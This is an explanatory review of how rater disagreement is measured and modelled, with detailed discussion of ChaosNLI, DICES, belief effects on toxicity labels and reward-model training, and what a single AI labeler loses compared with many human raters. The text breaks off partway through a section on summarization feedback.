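# Loss of human disagreement as a signal when one AI labeler replaces many raters

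## What rater disagreement is and how it is measured

Rater disagreement is the variation in the answers people give when they label the same item. A rater is anyone who labels items, such as a crowdworker who reads a chatbot's answer and marks it "safe" or "unsafe". AI developers use these labels to train and test models. Increasingly, they get the labels from another language model, called an AI labeler, which usually gives a single answer where a group of people would have given several.

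Suppose ten raters read two chatbot answers, A and B. All ten mark A as unsafe, while six mark B as unsafe and four mark it as safe. Majority vote keeps only the most frequent rating for each answer, so the dataset labels both "unsafe" and no longer shows that the raters disagreed about B.

Variance and entropy both measure disagreement among raters, and both are zero for every item after majority vote. If p is the share of raters who choose "unsafe", the variance of the ratings is p(1 − p). Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, use this variance as their measure of human disagreement. For A it is 1 × 0 = 0. For B it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25 that an even split would give. Entropy, which also works with more than two labels, is the sum of each label's share multiplied by the logarithm of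 that share, with the sign changed. In base 2, A has an entropy of 0 bits and B an entropy of 0.97 bits, out of a possible 1. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, prefer entropy to counting the raters outside the majority, because the count ignores how the minority divides. With three labels, splits of 60/40/0 and 60/20/20 both leave 40% outside the majority, but their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37 bits.

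The alternative is to keep the human label distribution, which is the share of raters who chose each label. A distribution used as a label, such as 60% unsafe and 40% safe, is called a soft label, and a single answer is called a hard label.

### Where the spread comes from

When raters split 6 to 4 on whether an item is unsafe, the four dissenters may have been careless, may have read unclear instructions differently, or may hold a different view of what is unsafe. The split is the same in each case. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers about labeling projects, and they sort labeling problems into five sources. An error occurs when a rater doesn't follow the instructions, often because they are tired or scanning for keywords. Ambiguity means that the instructions are unclear, and impossibility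 means that the item lacks the information a rater would need. Subjectivity covers answers that depend on the rater's values, beliefs or feelings. The fifth source is the rater's identity, which covers labels that come from the wrong kind of rater.

*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives simple examples of disagreement. In "Berlin decided ...", raters may tag Berlin as a place or as an organization until someone writes a rule for city names that stand for governments. Whether a post with a reclaimed slur is hate speech can depend on who wrote it, and no rule helps a rater who doesn't know who that was. Confusing these cases affects the raters as well as the data. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers treated widespread low agreement as error and refused to pay large groups of raters, although disagreement on that scale is more likely to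 come from a fault in the task.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested how much rater disagreement is error by asking raters to review their own labels. The task was natural language inference, in which a rater decides whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it, or does neither. Four raters labeled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. For example, one text said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement was that they can cost as much as $5. Two raters had answered "neither", one "follows" and one "contradicts". On review, the raters who had answered "follows" and "contradicts" withdrew their labels, leaving only "neither".

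That item was not typical. Across the dataset, raters stood by 89% of their explanations. Of the 878 distinct labels on the 500 items, 129 lost the support of every rater who had given them, and the average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50. Errors were therefore common, but most of the variation remained. These figures should be read with some caution because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew the items from material on which earlier raters had disagreed. The raters also saw each other's explanations during the review, so some withdrawals may be changes of mind rather than corrected mistakes.

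Raters sometimes give different answers that are equally correct. The raters of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, sorted their own mismatches into categories, including one for such answers. They had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted equally correct answers as agreement, agreement was at least 72% on every question. They attributed most of the remaining mismatches to subjective interpretation.

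Real differences of outlook can follow group lines. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, describe a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable communities in Chicago, in which community members marked more posts as aggressive than student raters did. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports substantial disagreement even within a fairly homogeneous pool of raters. The mix of causes also varies by task. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which compares earlier classifications of causes, Sandri and colleagues found in 2023 that subjectivity was the main cause of disagreement in offensive-language detection. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, warn of circular reasoning in which researchers infer from the variation in labels that a task is subjective, then cite its subjectivity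 to explain the variation.

### One true label or several

The older statistical treatment assumes that each item has one true label. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often individual observers err in compiling patient records when nobody knows the correct answers. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter in the manual for the statistical software Stan, sets out their model in current notation. Item i has a true category z, and the categories occur at rates π. Each rater j has a table of error rates θ, which gives the probability of each possible answer for every true category. The probability that an item belongs to category k is proportional to π for that category multiplied by the θ values of all the ratings the item received. Since nobody knows the true categories or the error rates,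 an algorithm computes probable categories from provisional error rates, re-estimates the error rates from those categories, and repeats until the estimates settle.

If safe and unsafe answers are equally common and every rater is right 80% of the time, the model can be applied to the two chatbot answers as follows. Each "unsafe" vote multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "safe" vote divides them by 4. The odds for A are 4 to the tenth power, about a million to one. The odds for B are 4 to the power of 6 − 4, or 16 to 1. The model thus turns a 60% majority into a 94% probability and treats the four dissenting votes as mistakes. This is sensible for a diagnosis, and it improves on majority vote because a reliable rater can outweigh several poor ones. But the 94% is the probability that the answer is in fact unsafe. It does not estimate how many people would call the answer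 unsafe, and the model has no term for a rater who understood the question and holds another view.

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, rejected the assumption that each example has one correct label. They asked crowdworkers to identify the medical relation between two terms in a sentence. When a sentence described antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". Another sentence said that, with antibiotics in short supply, DDT was used in the Second World War to control the insects that carry typhus. Workers split between "treats" and "prevents" on this one, because it implies a relation without stating one. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement is information about the sentence, and they used it to score each sentence's clarity. They count the votes for each relation, treat the counts as a vector, and take the cosine between that vector and the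 unit vector for the most popular relation. A unanimous vote scores 1, and a 6-to-4 split scores 6/√(36 + 16) = 0.83. Unclear sentences then carry less weight in training and testing.

Aroyo and Welty's system still labels some workers low quality, namely those who keep disagreeing with the crowd and have no like-minded colleagues. It sets aside the least clear sentences first, so that workers are not penalized for being given unclear ones. Aroyo and Welty objected to removing disagreement in advance. More detailed guidelines do raise agreement, they argued, but by pushing raters into choices they may not believe. This conflicts with Harvey and colleagues, who list better instructions among the remedies for subjectivity. Which of them is right depends on what the labels are for. A rule can settle what a company will count as unsafe, but not what people think is unsafe. Aroyo and Welty also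 claimed that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, but the sentences they studied do not establish that, and the clarity score does not depend on it.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, called the newer view "human label variation", which is now its usual name. The term means plausible variation between raters, whether because an item is ambiguous, a question is subjective or several answers are correct. It excludes attention slips. Plank avoided the word "disagreement" because it implies that the answers cannot all be right. She accepts majority vote for questions such as whether an image contains a bird, but objects to it for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. Her main practical request was that researchers publish each rater's labels, even if only for part of a dataset, because nobody can reconstruct them from the majority label.

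Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, and argue that majority vote silences minorities on subjective tasks. They cite work on "jury learning", a method that lets a developer choose the demographic make-up of a simulated panel; changing the panel altered 14% of toxicity decisions. They also question unanimity, because raters on crowdwork platforms report losing pay when they depart from the expected answer, and some therefore guess what the client wants. A 10-to-0 vote may then partly reflect the risk of losing pay. The review is a thematic synthesis, so it documents this pressure but does not estimate how many labels the pressure has changed.

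### Modelling error and interpretation separately

If the spread contains both mistakes and legitimate differences, a statistical model should have a place for each. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, build one from the theory of measurement error in surveys and psychological tests. In their framework the label that rater i gives to item j on occasion t depends on five things:

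- μ<sub>j</sub>, the interpretation of the item that the population shares
- δ<sub>ij</sub>, this rater's stable departure from that interpretation
- β<sub>j</sub>, the difficulty of the item for everyone
- ρ<sub>i</sub>, the rater's habits across all items, such as a tendency to miss sarcasm
- σ<sub>ijt</sub>, the accident of the occasion, such as tiredness or distraction

The older view lacks the δ term, which Chew and colleagues illustrate with the remark "You're being ridiculous". One rater calls it offensive twice, and another calls it inoffensive both times. Both raters are consistent, but they differ on what counts as offensive. If instead a rater calls a remark offensive on Monday and inoffensive on Tuesday, and on reflection stands by Tuesday's answer, Monday's label belongs under σ.

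These two situations look identical when each rater labels an item only once. To separate them, researchers need raters who label the same items more than once, and enough overlap between raters and items to distinguish a strict rater from a difficult item. Raters' explanations and information about the raters also help. Such data are rare. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, that found only 56 papers that reported checking whether raters agreed with themselves over time.

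The VariErr data come close to the requirement, and Chew and colleagues analyzed them under two definitions of error. When error meant departing from the consensus label, items differed more than raters did, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale. When error meant a label that the rater later rejected, raters differed more than items did, with standard deviations of 1.19 and 0.05. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a departure from consensus that other items had, but only 0.68 times the odds of a rater rejecting their own label. Raters who disagreed with the majority on ambiguous items mostly stood by their labels. The ninefold figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items partly from the pattern of labels.

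They conclude that the task fits individual interpretations better than a single truth, but a further analysis of who accepted whose labels makes that conclusion look too strong. By their own criterion, individual interpretation should appear as large variance between label authors and between particular author-judge pairs. Those variances were 0.02 and 0.23, against 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, was in how strict the four judges were. This pattern is a mixture of shared difficulty and personal standards, which Chew and colleagues also expect in most labeling tasks. They acknowledge that two raters may agree consistently because they use the same shortcut, rather than because they share a worldview.

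### Measures of agreement and distance

Percent agreement is the share of rater pairs that gave the same label. Ten raters form 45 pairs, and on item A all 45 agree. On item B, the six raters who chose "unsafe" form 15 agreeing pairs and the four who chose "safe" form 6, so agreement is 21/45, or 47%.

Some agreement arises by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two raters. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Suppose two raters each mark 90 of 100 comments as safe and agree on 90 of them overall. Two people who guessed at those rates would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of comments, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.44. If each had marked half the comments as safe, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction to any number of raters. In VariErr, alpha rose from 0.35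 to 0.50 after raters withdrew their own errors.

Kappa and alpha summarize agreement across a whole dataset, so they do not show which items raters disagreed on. They also measure consistency, not correctness. Harvey and colleagues point out that raters can agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way. Munir and colleagues object that these statistics penalize real differences of opinion as if they were faults. This objection holds whenever a project aims for a high score.

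To compare an AI labeler with people, researchers need measures that work on distributions. One of the two that Ni and colleagues use is the correlation of variances, which measures whether the model predicts more disagreement on the items where people disagree more. Suppose the share of people choosing a given label is 0.4 on one item and 0.5 on another, and the model predicts 0.1 and 0.2. The human variances are 0.24 and 0.25, and the model's are 0.09 and 0.16. Both increase from the first item to the second, so the correlation is 1, even though the model has badly underestimated the disagreement. The measure also can't distinguish a share of 0.2 from a share of 0.8, because both have the same variance.

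Total variation distance detects both failures. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With two labels, it equals the difference between the predicted and human shares for either label, so a prediction of 0.9 against a human share of 0.6 has a distance of 0.3. However, predictions with a lower average distance can be worse at ranking items by how divided the raters are. For human shares of 0.33 and 0.40, predictions of 0.40 and 0.33 have a lower average distance (0.07) than predictions of 0.15 and 0.40 (0.09), but only the second pair correctly ranks the second item as more divided.

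An AI labeler that answers "unsafe" to both A and B matches the majority on each, so its accuracy is 100%. Its distance from the human distribution is 0 on A and 0.4 on B. Its variance is zero on every item, so its correlation with human variance is undefined.

### A divided population, a doubtful person and a model's probability

"60% unsafe" can mean that 60% of a population calls an answer unsafe, that one person is 60% confident it is unsafe, or that a language model assigns a 60% probability to the word "unsafe" as its next token, the unit of text it produces at each step.

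Disagreement between raters is different from doubt within each rater. If six of ten raters are certain that an answer is unsafe and the other four are certain that it is safe, the group is split but nobody is in doubt. If all ten are 60% confident that it is unsafe, and each must pick one label, the vote is 10 to 0 despite their doubt. Gruber and colleagues make a similar distinction between subjective questions, on which each rater may be consistent while the group divides, and ambiguous ones, which make individuals waver too. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) treats disagreement between raters, a rater's reliability and a rater's confidence as separate indicators.

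To record raters' doubt, researchers have to ask about it. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) showed images of digits to 480 people, who answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. On ordinary handwritten digits, an average of 14% of an image's raters used "unsure" at least once, compared with 42% on computer-generated ambiguous digits. The ambiguous images came with labels drawn from a model's probabilities. Even on a task as simple as reading digits, those probabilities were a poor substitute for asking people, because the most popular human answer was a different digit on about a third of these images.

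The same gap appears with language. Mickus and colleagues compared human disagreement with several indicators from 29 models, which were small by current standards, and found positive but fairly weak, nonlinear correlations. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, Lee, An and Thorne (2023) tried to recover human splits from larger models, using token probabilities and repeated sampling, but neither method worked with the models of that time. There is no general reason for a model's confidence to match human agreement, since a model could predict with high confidence that people are divided, or give a low-confidence answer to a question on which everyone agrees.

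### Preference labels and chatbot training

Much of the labeling behind chatbots consists of preference labels, each recording which of two answers a rater judged better. Developers train a reward model on many such labels, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, so that it can score any answer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model does. An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares answers for evaluation rather than training.

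The fifth source of trouble named by Harvey and colleagues, the identity of the rater, applies here. Their example is a task meant to elicit human preferences in which an AI supplies the answers. Even a careful, consistent label that matches the majority's choice is the wrong kind of evidence in such a task, because the purpose was to find out what people prefer.

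## Datasets that collected many ratings per item

Researchers need many ratings of an item to see how people divide over it, but projects usually collect only three to five, according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). ChaosNLI and DICES have around a hundred ratings for many of their items, which is enough to check whether a split is more than chance in who answered. ChaosNLI covers the meaning of sentences and DICES covers the safety of chatbot answers, and their splits have different causes.

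### ChaosNLI

The task in ChaosNLI is natural language inference, as in the VariErr study. Raters read a context and judge whether a statement is "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or "neither". For example, if the context is that a guitarist is playing in a band, the statement "Some people are performing" is definitely correct.

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI. According to *SHALA-LLM* (2026), workers created the SNLI pairs by reading a photo caption and writing one statement that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. MNLI is modeled on SNLI but covers a wider range of speech and writing. Nie and colleagues also relabeled 1,532 items from a third dataset, αNLI, in which raters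 choose the event that better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end.

One SNLI caption describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and raters judged the statement that the person is falling to safety with it. Three of the five original raters called the statement correct and two chose "neither". The hundred new raters split 50 to 50. Some readers evidently accept gliding under a parachute as falling to safety, while others notice that the caption mentions neither a fall nor danger.

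With the larger sample, the most popular label changed on 25% of the SNLI items, 32% of the MNLI items and 11% of the αNLI items, which originally had only one label each. One caption described a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the original raters had voted 3 to 2 that she was listening to music. Of the new raters, 93 chose "neither".

Nie and colleagues chose pairs on which only three of the five original raters had agreed, so these rates do not apply to SNLI and MNLI as a whole. They drew the pairs from full sets of about 10,000 each, and the overturned labels make up 4% of the SNLI set and 5% of the MNLI set. Those figures are minimums, since nobody relabeled the rest. In a pilot with 50 raters per item, even SNLI pairs with a 5-to-0 vote had an average entropy of 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the pairs in ChaosNLI.

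Careless raters could also produce splits, so Nie and colleagues tested their workers on easy items that at least 95% of people answer the same way. About 40% of applicants for the SNLI and MNLI work failed the entry test. Easy items also made up about a tenth of the later work, and anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 75% lost access to the task. The remaining workers got about 92% of the easy items right. An 8% error rate could explain the seven dissenters on the headphones item, but not an even split.

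Nie and colleagues then took 200 items from each source and collected another 100 labels for each item from a new set of workers. The two crowds chose the same majority label on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. The average Jensen–Shannon distance between their full label distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical, was 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI. Two random samples of 100 people from the same population would differ by about as much. The splits are therefore repeatable, at least among crowdworkers of this kind, though they may include misreadings that many people share.

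Nie and colleagues tested some of the best models of 2020, such as BERT and RoBERTa. The models matched the majority label on about 90% of the items with the most human agreement and about 50% of those with the least. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because when people split almost evenly, one or two votes decide the majority label, and even a perfect reader could not predict it. Most of the errors the models shared were on low-agreement items, so Nie and colleagues questioned whether trying to raise scores on those items was worthwhile.

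A model could also be accurate without its probabilities matching the human distribution. On the MNLI items, RoBERTa-large had the highest accuracy, but its probabilities were slightly further from the human distribution (0.311) than equal probabilities for every label were (0.302). Researchers still use ChaosNLI for this comparison, as in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026).

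### Whether disagreement persists with more ratings

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked whether disagreement among raters is noise that would average out with more ratings. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and had 50 raters judge each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable raters and pairs with too few usable ratings, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

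The ratings of a pair should form a single bell curve if the disagreement is noise around one answer, and two peaks if raters fall into two camps. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings and fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture that could have several to the rest. They checked which model better predicted the ten ratings. A mixture can always fit the ratings it was built on at least as well as a single curve can, but it should predict new ratings better only if the extra peaks are real.

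On 20% of the pairs, the mixture had a second peak with more than a fifth of the total weight, and the mixtures rarely predicted the new ratings worse than the single curve did. On one of these pairs, raters disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. Most pairs had a single peak, so one label or an average summarizes them reasonably well. The 20% figure is a rough estimate because ratings on a slider can pile up at one end and tail off toward the middle. A mixture may then fit them better than a single curve even though the raters don't form separate groups.

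Raters might also split because a sentence on its own leaves out details, which each person fills in differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this by presenting the same comparison as two single words, as two sentences, or as a paragraph and a sentence. Disagreement increased with context, from a variance of 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. In one example, people agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that it did not, while a smaller group remained neutral. Longer texts are more tiring, which could explain some of the extra variance. Fatigue is less likely to explain separate camps, but the evidence for those increased only between words and sentences, not between sentences and paragraphs.

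### DICES

DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) contains 1,340 conversations from a collection in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an undesirable answer. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply in each conversation. In one part, DICES-990, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, each of which received 60 to 70 ratings. In the other, DICES-350, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations.

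For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups defined by age and by race or ethnicity. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the 104 who remained, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Each rater answered 16 questions about possible problems, including harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. A single "yes" made that person's overall rating "unsafe", so two raters could both rate a conversation "unsafe" while objecting to different things. About 60% of the overall ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

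Many of the replies are mild. In a DICES-990 conversation that *SimBench* (2025) reproduces, the chatbot tells a user who has been giving short answers that they don't have to talk to it. Others touch on violent history. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. The groups are small, so this 34-point gap has a standard error of about 14 points. Homan and colleagues chose the conversation as an illustration, so it shows how ratings can split along group lines but not how often they do.

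Trust and safety experts also labeled the DICES-350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. On 30% of all the conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd's majority said "safe". The experts write the rating guidelines, so the gap may partly exist because they were applying a policy while the crowd was giving opinions.

Removing unreliable raters may have hidden some disagreement. Homan and colleagues list unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one warning sign. They examined each suspected rater's answers by hand before excluding anyone, but a careful rater with unpopular views would still have come under suspicion.

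### Which group differences held up

In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) tested whether members of a demographic group agree with each other more than with everyone else. They divided the agreement within each group by the agreement between the group and other raters, so a ratio of 1 means membership makes no difference. They then repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the 104 raters and recalculated the ratios to see what chance could produce. Ordinary significance tests would be misleading here because they treat a rater's 350 answers as independent.

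Age and gender had no significant effect on their own, and among the racial and ethnic groups only Latine raters stood out, with a ratio of 1.14. Larger differences appeared when Prabhakaran and colleagues combined race with gender. White men had the highest ratio, 1.26. Asian women had the lowest, 0.54, which means they agreed more with other raters than with each other. After a correction for the false positives expected when testing many groups, only the ratio for White men remained significant. White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly 3 to 1, compared with about 2 to 1 for all raters.

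Most of the disagreement was within groups. Even Latine women, the most cohesive group, had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.24.

Homan and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a regression on 252 raters from both parts of DICES. Race and gender had little clear effect separately, but some combinations of them had a clear effect. They estimate that East Asian women were 54% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than White raters to rate one safe. However, these combinations added little to the model. Demographics and the round of data collection together explained 28% of the variation in ratings without them and 30% with them. The largest differences were between the rounds, which used different raters and partly different conversations, so the share due to demographics is probably well below 30%. They also report a strong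 effect of age, but contradict themselves on its direction. Older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings according to the text, but fewer "unsafe" ones according to a figure caption.

DICES-350 can't reveal differences between countries, since all its raters were in the United States. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), a related study of chatbot conversations, found significant differences between raters from different regions, but also between raters from different labeling platforms. Prabhakaran and colleagues also applied their test to D3, a dataset in which 4,309 raters from 21 countries judged how offensive social media posts were. After correction, the ratios for North America (1.31), Sub-Saharan Africa (1.36) and Western Europe (1.22) were all significant. These ratios are about as large as the one for White men in DICES.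 More ratios were significant in D3 at least partly because it had about forty times as many raters.

### How beliefs predict toxicity labels

Race, age and gender only roughly indicate what people believe. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured beliefs directly. They asked 641 people in the United States how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. The participants then answered questions about their attitudes to race, free speech, tradition and other subjects.

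For the anti-Black posts, the best predictor of how racist raters found them was a scale of racist beliefs, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. Raters who scored higher on this scale tended to rate the posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so the scale accounts for about a third of the variance in those ratings (0.57² = 0.32). The belief that hate speech does harm had a correlation of 0.53, and conservative politics −0.44. The rater's race mattered much less. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black participants gave an average rating of 3.85 and White participants 3.59. A pool balanced by race could therefore still lean toward one view if its members share the same attitudes.

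Part of the correlation with racist beliefs is almost inevitable, because one of the posts played down anti-Black racism, and people who agree with it have little reason to call it racist. For the same reason, the choice of raters affects the label.

Beliefs were weaker predictors for the other posts. Traditional values correlated at 0.25 with finding the swearing offensive, and racist beliefs correlated at only 0.09 with rating the posts in African American English as racist. In a second study by Sap and colleagues, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters for each. The results for anti-Black posts were in the same direction, and conservative raters found posts in African American English both more offensive and more racist. All these raters gave their own opinions without a definition of toxicity. Sap and colleagues accept that labels may vary less in projects that give detailed definitions.

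They also ran a small test of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. This suggests that a system trained on pooled labels can match one group's view more closely than another's, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

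### Ambiguous wording and contested judgments

The splits in ChaosNLI come mostly from the sentences. One person can see both readings of the parachute item, and a new crowd divides in nearly the same way as the old one. In DICES, the split depends more on who the raters are. If the group rates for the "lynching tree" conversation held for larger pools, 36% of an all-White pool, 70% of an all-Black pool and 53% of an even mix would call the reply unsafe. The majority label would depend on who was recruited, even if every rater were careful and consistent.

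A single label therefore loses different information in each dataset. The parachute sentence has two reasonable readings, and a single label hides this ambiguity, which a developer could resolve by rewriting the sentence. On the "lynching tree" item, the label hides a difference between groups of people. Rewording would not remove that difference, so the developer has to decide whose judgment the label should represent.

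The contrast is a matter of degree. Some chatbot replies are ambiguous as well as contested, and readers elsewhere might interpret the ChaosNLI sentences differently, which comparing two crowds recruited in the same way cannot test. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, for example, accepted only raters from five countries where English is the native language.

### How many raters reveal a split

Suppose 60% of a population would call one answer unsafe and 90% would call another unsafe. If n randomly chosen people rate an answer, the share who call it unsafe has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share in the whole population. With three raters, the standard error for the first answer is √(0.24/3) ≈ 0.28, or 28 percentage points, which is almost as large as the 30-point difference between the two answers.

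The table also shows how often a researcher would confuse the two items by guessing whichever split makes the observed votes more likely.

| Raters | Standard error, 60/40 item | Standard error, 90/10 item | 60/40 mistaken for 90/10 | 90/10 mistaken for 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 points | 17 points | 22% | 27% |
| 10 | 15 points | 9 points | 17% | 7% |
| 20 | 11 points | 7 points | 5% | 4% |
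| 100 | 5 points | 3 points | about 0.01% | about 0.01% |

With three raters, the researcher would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Ten raters help, but a 60/40 item still gets eight or more "unsafe" votes 17% of the time. About 20 raters bring both error rates to around 5%, and with 100 the two items are almost impossible to confuse. Telling closer splits apart takes more raters. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested a panel of 32 AI judges on ChaosNLI. It uses the general rule that the expected squared error of a sample of human labels is inversely proportional to the sample size. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many raters.

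Sampling error also explains many of the overturned labels in ChaosNLI. When five raters choose between two labels and split 3 to 2, the probability that the three chose the less popular label equals that label's share in the population, which is 40% for a 60/40 item and 10% for a 90/10 item. The overturn rates of 25% for SNLI and 32% for MNLI lie between these values, so they do not imply that the original raters did poor work.

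Comparisons between groups need more raters because each group has its own sampling error. The 104 raters in DICES-350 include only nine White men and four multiracial women. With four raters, the standard error on an evenly divided item is 25 percentage points. Researchers can combine results across the 350 conversations, but four people may still be a poor sample of their group.

The best number of raters per item also depends on the purpose. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines how to divide an evaluation budget between more items and more raters so that statistical tests are reliable. With one error measure, the best number on DICES rose from 40 to 100 when the simulation accounted for each rater's behavior across items. A similar change raised it from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. Plank considers the balance between more data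 and more raters an open problem. At a fixed price per label, 100 ratings for each of 350 conversations cost as much as three ratings for each of about 11,700.

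## What human-feedback training did with disagreement before AI labelers

Researchers built ChaosNLI and DICES to study how people's judgments differ. Developers who trained chatbots on human feedback mainly needed large numbers of preference labels, and they usually asked only one person about each comparison, which left no record of whether others would have judged it differently. Disagreement still reached the reward model indirectly, because different people judged similar comparisons differently and the model had to fit all their labels with one set of scores.

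### How a reward model stores a 60/40 split

Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari game players from human comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A contractor watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and either chose the better one, called them equally good or said they couldn't be compared. The researchers stored ties as 50/50 soft labels and left out pairs the contractor couldn't compare. A 50/50 label therefore recorded one person's indifference, not disagreement between raters. On most of the Atari games, human labels worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. The researchers suggest that inconsistency between contractors labeling the same game may be one reason.

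To turn choices into scores, they used the Bradley–Terry formula. If r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> are the reward model's scores for A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and 60 prefer A. If all 100 labels go into training, the average loss is −0.6 ln P − 0.4 ln(1 − P), where P is the model's predicted probability that A is preferred. This loss is lowest when P is 0.6, which corresponds to a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, between the scores of A and B. If only the majority label goes in, the loss is −ln P, which keeps falling as the gap grows. It is 0.51 at a gap of 0.41, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. The gap therefore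 grows until regularization, such as a penalty on extreme values or early stopping, stops it.

A single person's label is also a hard label, but many such labels together can preserve a split. If one randomly chosen person judges each of 1,000 similar pairs, and each pair would divide people 60/40, about 600 of the labels will favor the more popular kind of answer. A reward model that can't tell the pairs apart will then learn a reward gap near 0.41. If three people judge each pair and only their majority counts, the share rises to 65% and the gap to 0.61. The majority of three is a better guide to what most people prefer on any one pair, but it exaggerates how much they agree. Single labels preserve the split only if the model doesn't memorize them, and later projects mostly guarded against that by training the reward model on each label once.

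### One person per comparison

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used human feedback to train models to summarize Reddit posts. They usually collected one label per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool so that the researchers could measure agreement. Raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

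Very different patterns of disagreement could produce that average. Every comparison might split people about 83 to 17, or 44% of comparisons might be unanimous while the other 56% split people evenly. Some comparisons did split raters almost evenly, including one between two summaries of a post whose writer dreads shopping for a wedding dress without a mother and fears crying in front of a future mother-in-law. One summary covered more of the post but wrongly said the writer had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but left out most of the story. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second, probably because they weighed accuracy and coverage differently.

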